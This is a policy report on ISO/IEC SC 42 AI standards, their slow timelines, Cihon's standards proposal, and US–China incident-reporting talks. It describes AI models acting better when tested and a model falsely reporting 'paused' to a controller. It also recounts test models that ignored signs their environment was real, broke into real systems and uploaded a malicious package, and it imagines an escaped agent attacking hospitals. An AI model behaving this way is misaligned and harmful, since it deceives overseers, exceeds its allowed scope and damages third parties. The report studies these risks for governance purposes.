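Functional safety, which prevents injuries when part of a machine fails, is an older engineering discipline than AI safety. SC 42 began a report in April 2020 on how functional safety applies to AI, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and published it as TR 5469 in January 2024.

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI, which a factory robot can illustrate. In the first, AI performs the safety function. For example, a neural network might watch a camera and stop the robot arm when a person comes too close. In the second, AI steers the arm, but a safety system without AI cuts the power if anyone crosses a light beam. In the third, engineers use AI to help design the circuit that cuts the power.

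The light beam is the most relevant of these to advanced AI. It works even if nobody understands the neural network, because it limits what the machine can do regardless of the network's output. A hard daily limit on how much money the invoice agent can send works the same way.

TR 5469 only provides information, so SC 42 started TS 22440 to set requirements on the same subject. In April 2024 it split the project into three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples, and set 1 April 2026 as the publication date. By September 2025 it had moved publication into its plans for the next 36 months, and in June 2026 all three parts were still committee drafts, according to ISO. A robot maker that wanted agreed international requirements for AI in a safety function could have been waiting since 2020.

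### Testing and incident reports

SC 42 created a series on testing AI, numbered 42119, in October 2024. The first part to appear, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, went to publication in August 2025. It adapts existing software-testing standards to AI. The tester identifies a system's risks and uses them to choose tests, so the result depends heavily on which risks the tester thinks of.

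Part 3 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). In April 2024 SC 42 expected to publish it in July 2025, but six months later moved the date to July 2026. In June 2026 the project was on a second version of its final draft.

Two newer parts are closer to what AI developers do now. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and Part 8 covers assessing the quality of systems that answer written prompts, such as chatbots. Both were at the first stage of drafting in June 2026.

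In July 2025, SC 42 also registered the ISO/IEC project *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, which will specify what information belongs in a report of an AI incident. If a Chinese company and an American one recorded incidents in the same way, a researcher could compare the records and notice that the same fault had occurred at both. But the standard will not require anyone to write a report or share it.

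### About three years per document

Durations in the table run from the SC 42 meeting that approved the project or agreed to ballot it, except in the last two rows, where they run from registration.

| Document | Start | Status | Months taken so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469, functional safety report | April 2020 | Published January 2024 | 45 |
| 42001, management system | October 2020 | Published December 2023 | 38 |
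| TS 8200, controllability | May 2021 | Published April 2024 | 35 |
| 42006, rules for auditors | November 2022 | Published July 2025 | 32 |
| TS 42119-3, verification and validation | April 2022 | Second final draft, June 2026 | 50 |
| 42105, human oversight | April 2023 | Final draft, June 2026 | 38 |
| TS 22440, functional safety requirements | April 2023 | Committee draft, June 2026 | 38 |
| 24970, logging of events in AI systems | March 2024 | Final draft, June 2026 | 27 |
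| 25870, incident reports | July 2025 | Early draft, June 2026 | 11 |

The four published documents took 37 or 38 months on average. This is close to the normal limit in the ISO and IEC rules, so SC 42 is not unusually slow for a standards committee, but leading AI developers replace their models several times in that period. In April 2024, SC 42 set a deadline of October 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT, for adding generative AI to its basic vocabulary.

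The more likely causes of the delays are the number of steps every draft has to go through and the growing number of projects competing for the same volunteers. Rivalry between governments does not seem to explain them. SC 42 agreed without objection to the later date for TS 42119-3 and the new timetable for TS 22440, and the Chinese-edited TS 8200 finished faster than most.

### The distance from frontier risks

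In 2025 and 2026, the companies that build the most capable models and the government institutes that test them worked on rather different problems from the subcommittee's. They evaluated models for dangerous abilities and studied deception, including models that behave better when they can tell they are being tested. They also studied agents that take actions nobody asked for.

In June 2026, no title in ISO's list of published and planned SC 42 documents mentioned dangerous capabilities, deception or agents. But a general standard may apply to a problem that its title doesn't mention. TS 8200 clearly applies to agents, for example, and so will the standards on human oversight and logging.

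SC 42's documents are much less useful on deception. TS 8200 describes three ways for a controller to learn a system's state. The controller can request the value of a parameter, receive signals the system sends, or watch what the system physically does. The first two work only if the system reports accurately. A model that reported "paused" while it kept working would appear to meet the first condition for controllability, so a designer would need independent evidence of what the model was doing. Ordinary testing has a similar weakness, since it assumes a system will behave in use roughly as it did in the test.

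One published document, TS 6254 (September 2025), might help a little. It describes methods for explaining how a machine-learning model arrives at its results. Researchers use some methods of this kind to look for reasoning that does not appear in a model's output, but the purpose of TS 6254 is to explain results to users, companies and regulators.

SC 42's red teaming project comes closest to addressing dangerous capabilities. A standard method for attacking a model would make results from different laboratories easier to compare, but it would probably not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or what a developer should do on finding one. SC 42 is also drafting a "framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities", but this began as a taxonomy, and describing the kinds of things AI can do is very different from measuring whether a particular model can cause severe harm.

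The distant "potential AGI related topic" in SC 42's 2025 plan might have nothing to do with safety, because Working Group 5, which listed it, deals mainly with computing methods and performance. The plan also collects ideas from each group rather than commitments. Still, no other group listed AGI, so nobody in SC 42 seems to have considered it urgent.

Agents appear a little earlier in the plan. One group wanted to look at managing data for "agentic AI" within 12 months, and another hoped to identify projects on AI agents and human-machine teams within 36 months. The ITU's Study Group 17 was already drafting standards on the security and identity of agents, so SC 42 was behind another standards body on this subject as well as the developers.

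The newest projects, on red teaming, incident reports and what ISO lists as "Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems", are closer to current problems than most of what SC 42 has published. SC 42 can also change its priorities. The 2025 plan reserved Part 8 of the testing series for systems that keep learning after release, and put it five or more years away. By June 2026 SC 42 had reassigned Part 8 to the project on systems that answer prompts and had started work on that project.

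But if the document on incident reporting takes as long as the four already published, it will appear in the second half of 2028. The red-teaming standard would probably follow in late 2028 or 2029. By then, the models and the ways of attacking them will have changed a great deal.

### One incident in 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case that these standards might have affected. Anthropic was testing the hacking abilities of its Claude models and told them they were in a simulation. A setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and in four incidents they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal these actions, but it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued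 their tasks recklessly.

A management system is good at preventing errors like the mistake in the setup. Under 42001, a developer should assess the risks of an activity like this and choose controls. An obvious control would be for a second person to confirm that the test network had no route to the internet, though 42001 does not prescribe that check. Anthropic had held a certificate since January 2025, so either the certificate did not cover this testing or the company's routines did not catch the mistake.

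TS 8200 might have helped more. A designer who followed it would have asked which states were unsafe, and "attacking a computer outside the test" is an easy one to think of. The model would have been in that state even while doing exactly what the test called for. The designer could then have added a signal showing which addresses the model was contacting, and a control point that cut the connection. As far as is known, the models could still have received an instruction to stop, so they were not "out of control" as TS 8200 defines it, but the controller needed to know when to give that instruction.

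The clause on irreversible effects applies too. Anthropic could ask the repository to remove a malicious package, but it could not undo any effects on computers that had already downloaded it, which is a good reason to block uploads in advance instead of relying on someone to notice them.

Other documents would have helped mainly afterwards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, once finished, should make it easier to reconstruct what a model did and when. The incident-reporting standard would let researchers compare Anthropic's account with other developers' accounts, though Anthropic published its own without such a standard. The red-teaming standard might eventually cover how to isolate a model during an attack test, but it had barely been drafted by the summer of 2026.

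None of these documents covers the models' part in the incident. Anthropic's engineers made the connection by mistake, but a more cautious model would have noticed that the systems were real and stopped. To test for that caution, a developer would need to give a model increasing evidence that a supposed simulation is real and record when it stops. SC 42 has not published a method for this kind of test, and none of its listed projects is specifically about one.

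## Whether consensus standards can carry work on the most capable AI systems

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) proposed using international standards to make advanced AI safer, about a year after SC 42 was formed. Peter Cihon wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. He feared that countries would compete for AI companies by regulating them lightly, and that developers racing each other would neglect safety. He thought a new international agency might suit the problem, but ISO and the IEC already existed, and governments and large companies already enforced many of their standards.

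### Why standards might build trust

Cihon expected standards to bring safety practices to laboratories that had none. Companies in nearly 160 countries had adopted the ISO and IEC standard for managing information security, and a checklist for AI researchers might spread in the same way. Before starting a project, a team would write down exactly what the system should do, what they had done to make it robust, and how they would check its behaviour.

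Cihon also thought standards could help rival laboratories trust each other. Publishing everything about an advanced system helps others build it, but total secrecy leaves rivals to assume the worst. A laboratory that publicly commits to a known standard can show competitors something about how it operates without revealing what it has made. He hoped early agreement on definitions and measurements would lead to larger agreements, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol.

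The ozone comparison is less encouraging than it first seems. Cihon himself notes that the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them, because it wanted its foreign competitors to face the same limits. The early agreement helped, but some of the pressure for a ban came from a national law that already bound a large company.

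Safety standards probably need outside pressure to spread. A company follows a Wi-Fi standard willingly because its laptops otherwise couldn't connect to other companies' routers. Safety is more like pollution control, since each developer benefits when the others are careful but loses time by being careful itself. Some environmental standards have spread anyway. In 2017 there were more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, although getting one could cost over $100,000 per site. Companies paid partly because a certificate improved their standing with regulators. Cihon acknowledged that ISO 14001 had not solved environmental problems, and he expected AI standards to be only a partial solution too.

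### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Cihon described several ways a voluntary standard can acquire force. The best known is the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, but it covers only products and their related processes, so it cannot spread a standard for fundamental research. It would not have applied to the 2026 tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, because no product was being imported. Governments may also depart from a standard for urgent reasons of safety or national security, which they could plausibly cite for almost any rule on advanced AI.

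Governments can also require a standard when they buy things, which may be the easiest route politically because it doesn't take a new law. Public buyers in the EU must use European or international standards where they exist. The US Defense Department writes some standards into its software contracts, although individual managers decide which ones and can drop parts that don't fit. It is unclear how often public buyers now ask for 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

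Regulation can give standards more force, but it has done little for SC 42's standards in Europe so far. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a company complies if it follows a suitable standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that SC 42's documents, including 42001, do not have this effect without such a citation. The European bodies' adoption of 42001 in March 2026 therefore did not create the presumption by itself. SC 42 and the European committees have also written separate texts on AI cybersecurity, and a company that wants to follow both must work out for itself how they correspond.

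Auditing has advanced the most, since outside auditors now certify companies under 42001. Cihon envisioned much stricter oversight of high-risk projects than anything SC 42 has published, in which a certifier might monitor a laboratory's use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time.

### What became of Cihon's recommendations

Cihon recommended that leading AI companies learn how standards bodies work and that AI researchers join the committees. In 2019 Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and no leading AI organisation sat on the British one. SC 42 now has hundreds of experts, but it is hard to tell how many work on the most capable models. The certificates that Anthropic and IBM hold show that some developers use the standards, but not that they help to write them.

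He also suggested that AI organisations write standards elsewhere and bring them to ISO and the IEC, as Adobe did with PDF. A recognised outside organisation can submit a finished specification to JTC 1 for a vote by national bodies, and JTC 1 had approved over a hundred standards this way by 2019. If several developers agreed on a safe way to run a hacking test, they could write it down in a few months and submit it. The closest example so far is an American government project that drafts AI standards before any committee starts work on them.

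Cihon's call for more research has been fairly successful, and several papers since 2024 have examined which safety topics suit which group of countries. He wanted two standards in particular. One would set a safety process for AI research, and 42001 and the controllability document TS 8200 cover parts of this process. The other would measure AI systems' general capabilities in the same way everywhere, so that governments could base agreements on the results. SC 42 has worked on measuring performance on narrower tasks such as classification, but a common measure of dangerous capabilities still seems far away.

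His last recommendation was to use standards to change the culture of AI development, on the theory that researchers who repeat safe routines will come to value them. Culture is hard to measure, but it clearly still needs to improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports strong agreement among experts across companies and countries. It notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and it calls for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods.

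### Is the process too slow?

SC 42 takes about three years to produce a document, and companies will not wait. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) compares this to the early internet, when engineers adopted the fast-moving TCP/IP protocols and largely ignored OSI, a rival set that ISO had carefully negotiated. If the formal bodies cannot work faster, the largest AI companies will set the standards in practice, and their methods will be hard to replace once everyone depends on them.

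The paper proposes a hybrid process in which engineers develop and test a method in the open, and a standards body then ratifies it. Committees can also choose subjects that change slowly. In 2030, an incident report will probably still need to record what happened, when, and to which system, whereas a list of attacks on chatbots may be out of date before the ballot closes.

These answers are convincing for vocabulary, record-keeping and incident reports, but much less so for deciding which abilities make a model too dangerous to release, because that judgement depends on what the newest models can do and what defences exist. ISO and the IEC usually revise a standard every five years. A committee can start sooner but would still have to go through the ballots.

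### Safety institutes and the missing experts

SC 42's members are general standards organisations that must find AI expertise elsewhere. The people who best understand how the newest models misbehave mostly work at a few companies, which may not want to lend their best researchers to a committee for three years, or may send people mainly to protect their own interests.

Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and employ their own researchers, could fill part of this gap. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) predicts that their expertise and funding will improve and speed up work on standards. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compared three groups in which the institutes might contribute to that work.

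| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and ten mostly allied signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

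If these ratings are right, the committee with the broadest membership is the least suited to urgent work on the most capable models. Fort proposes using all three groups, with safety institutes active in each. The allies could write a standard quickly and later submit it to SC 42. In SC 42, each institute would advise its country's standards body and perhaps nominate experts for the working groups.

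This is sensible, but China might not welcome a text that American allies had already settled among themselves. The Chinese delegation complained for years about how JTC 1 handled WAPI and the IEEE's rival standard. Fort expected this kind of resistance.

The American institute has also changed since 2024. It is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. CAISI's focus areas, as listed in March 2026, include shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI and tracking strategic competition with China (NIST, 2026). Other slides from that month describe a goal of making the United States "a pre-eminent force" in AI technical standards (NIST, 2026). CAISI's researchers may still write excellent tests, but Chinese experts now have an obvious reason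 to be wary of them. Fort had hoped that the institutes would represent the public interest and balance the influence of companies.

### Are the results too general to help?

A committee can often reach consensus by leaving out whatever its members disagree about. For AI safety, that could include the number or test result at which a developer should stop. ISO's general approach to managing risk, for example, includes ways to "treat" a risk that do nothing to reduce the harm, such as accepting it or transferring it to someone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) deliberately excludes those options when it applies ISO's ideas to the most capable models.

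Rivalry does not seem to be the main cause of this generality. NIST is drafting a standard on AI testing without Chinese or Russian co-authors, and that draft will not cover specific testing methods either, leaving organisations to define their own requirements and objectives. Such standards may be general because the science is immature, or because a general text suits more users.

A general standard can still be useful if somebody else supplies the missing details. A regulator could set a limit and refer to an SC 42 document for the vocabulary and record-keeping. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* takes its risk terms from an ISO vocabulary and refers readers to SC 42's for AI terms, so researchers who study the most capable models already find the basic documents helpful. But the hardest decision, where to set the limit, is still made outside the committee, so most of the objection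 still stands.

### Which safety topics can rivals share?

Much of the most useful safety information is secret. A company that finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack cannot safely share the method with experts from dozens of countries, and American export law would often forbid it. A standards committee might therefore spend its time on less useful information.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation on four kinds of work might speed up dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

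| Area | Example | Main dangers of working with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Exposing details of hardware and security; a hidden flaw that lets a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States or companies steering the text to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | Use of the cluster to build more capable models; tampering |
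| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking ability | Revealing sensitive knowledge, or techniques that get better performance from a model |

Researchers have judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. A protocol mostly records what all sides already know, so nobody has to reveal much to help write it. Verification is more delicate, but engineers can design a check to reveal only what both sides have agreed to disclose. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

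Bucknall and colleagues also cite ISO and IEC, where countries agreed on security requirements for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own implementations secret. Developers might similarly agree on how to protect model weights from theft without describing their own defences.

Standards bodies routinely write protocols, and SC 42 has already started work on incident reports. It does not appear to have started on methods for checking how much computing power a rival used, which would be more useful for enforcing an international agreement on AI. Governments would have to decide what they want to verify before a committee could write a good method.

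The secrecy objection is therefore right about the details of dangerous capabilities, but it leaves a fair amount of useful work.

### Advantage and delay

A rival might also join a committee to help its own companies or to slow everyone else down. Cihon gave the example of 5G mobile networks, where companies earn money when a standard includes technology they have patented. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese companies have promoted ITU standards that suit them, and that WTO rules then help China justify imposing those standards on foreign firms in its market.

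According to the same paper, such misuse of standards bodies by Chinese participants is the exception, and the most influential bodies still work well. SC 42's record fits this view, since Chinese editors have produced ordinary technical documents there. NIST's stated goals show that the United States also seeks an advantage.

Delay probably does little harm now, because developers do not wait for SC 42 before releasing models. It would do more harm if governments postponed regulation until a standard was ready. A country or company that disliked the regulation could then gain a year or two by raising technical objections, and other members would struggle to prove bad faith. ISO and IEC rules limit this tactic with deadlines and two-thirds votes, but a government could protect itself better by issuing temporary regulations while it waited.

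### Summits, a database and American drafts

ISO, the IEC and the ITU have tried to coordinate their AI work at two summits, in New Delhi in October 2024 and in Seoul in December 2025. They said the Seoul summit would focus on standards that promote safety, transparency and inclusivity, according to ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024).

The three organisations made four commitments in their joint Seoul Statement. They will consider AI's social effects when they write standards, study how standards relate to human rights, involve a wider range of people, and work with companies to train people in AI. The statement calls for a "safe, and secure digital future", but none of the four commitments concerns dangerous capabilities, testing or incidents.

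ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports about 270 attendees from 49 countries, compared with the more than 300 from 65 countries forecast in ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The leaders did not name safety testing as a joint priority. They could have done so, even though a two-day summit could hardly settle technical questions such as a testing method.

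The shared database is more practical. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the three organisations proposed it in New Delhi in response to a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* reports that it opened in July 2025 with over 700 AI standards and technical reports from ISO, the IEC, the ITU, the IEEE and others. An engineer can use it to check whether someone has already written a standard on, say, logging. This should reduce duplication, but the database adds no new safety content.

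In March 2025 the American agency NIST began a trial meant to speed up standards work. It writes "zero drafts", detailed texts developed with public comment, and submits them to a standards body as proposals. Most of the early argument could then happen before the committee starts, and people who would never join a committee can take part by email.

For its Zero Drafts project, NIST offered four topics and chose two: testing, and public documentation of AI models and datasets. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the documentation draft came out in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. The testing draft was then still an outline. Since a standards body will need more time to turn either text into a standard, the project may not save much time overall. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work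 on AI standards, presented the faster process as still to be tested.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

While the standards bodies were working on these projects, the American and Chinese governments began to discuss AI directly. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his government had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) adds in *Bessent* that Chinese state media mentioned only discussions of issues "relating to AI".

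Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical.

The channel was still mostly a plan. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that the United States was going to propose it. The United States and China were still developing it on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. They also planned to exchange advice on testing advanced models. Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident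 Channel for Advanced Models*.

A working channel between Washington and Beijing could do things that SC 42 cannot. If an American developer's AI agent escaped from a test and started attacking Chinese hospitals, American officials could use the channel to warn Beijing within the hour, say that the attack was an accident, and share technical details that nobody would publish. SC 42 could provide a good form for recording the incident, but it has no duty or authority to warn anyone, and its members are standards bodies with no control over hospitals or armed forces.

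Governments can also make promises that a standards committee cannot. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A technical standard could define "human control" but could not commit either president to it.

The dialogue is much easier to interrupt, though. The two governments held formal AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more, but they did not agree on a new round until two years later, while SC 42 kept meeting. The talks depend on a few senior officials, and either president could cancel them after a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that negotiators have tried to protect the talks by keeping chip export controls off the agenda. ITU members similarly avoided the subjects that divided them.

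A warning line might survive a break in relations better than the rest of the dialogue, because governments need it most when relations are bad. But officials must believe what they hear on it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. If relations broke down before the line had carried any routine messages, officials might mistake a genuine warning for a trick.

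The dialogue also attracts more suspicion than SC 42 does. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a reason for the United States to keep talking and for China to say little. The two countries learn much less about each other from SC 42's drafts, so both can take part without worrying much about espionage.

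After a serious break in relations, American and Chinese experts could probably keep writing definitions, record formats and general methods in SC 42, as long as their governments let them attend. They could not use the committee to send an urgent warning or negotiate a limit on dangerous models. Some of them would know each other from years of meetings, which might help a little if officials later wanted to rebuild contact, but the experts could not speak for their governments.

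The two governments could make the dialogue less fragile by giving SC 42 the parts that don't need to be secret. For the channel to work, they must agree on what counts as a serious incident and what information a warning should contain. SC 42 is already working on the contents of a warning, but will probably not finish for about two years. The governments will therefore need their own definitions first, which they could later offer to SC 42 as a draft. If the channel then closed, other countries would still have the definitions, and American and Chinese companies could keep recording incidents in the same way.
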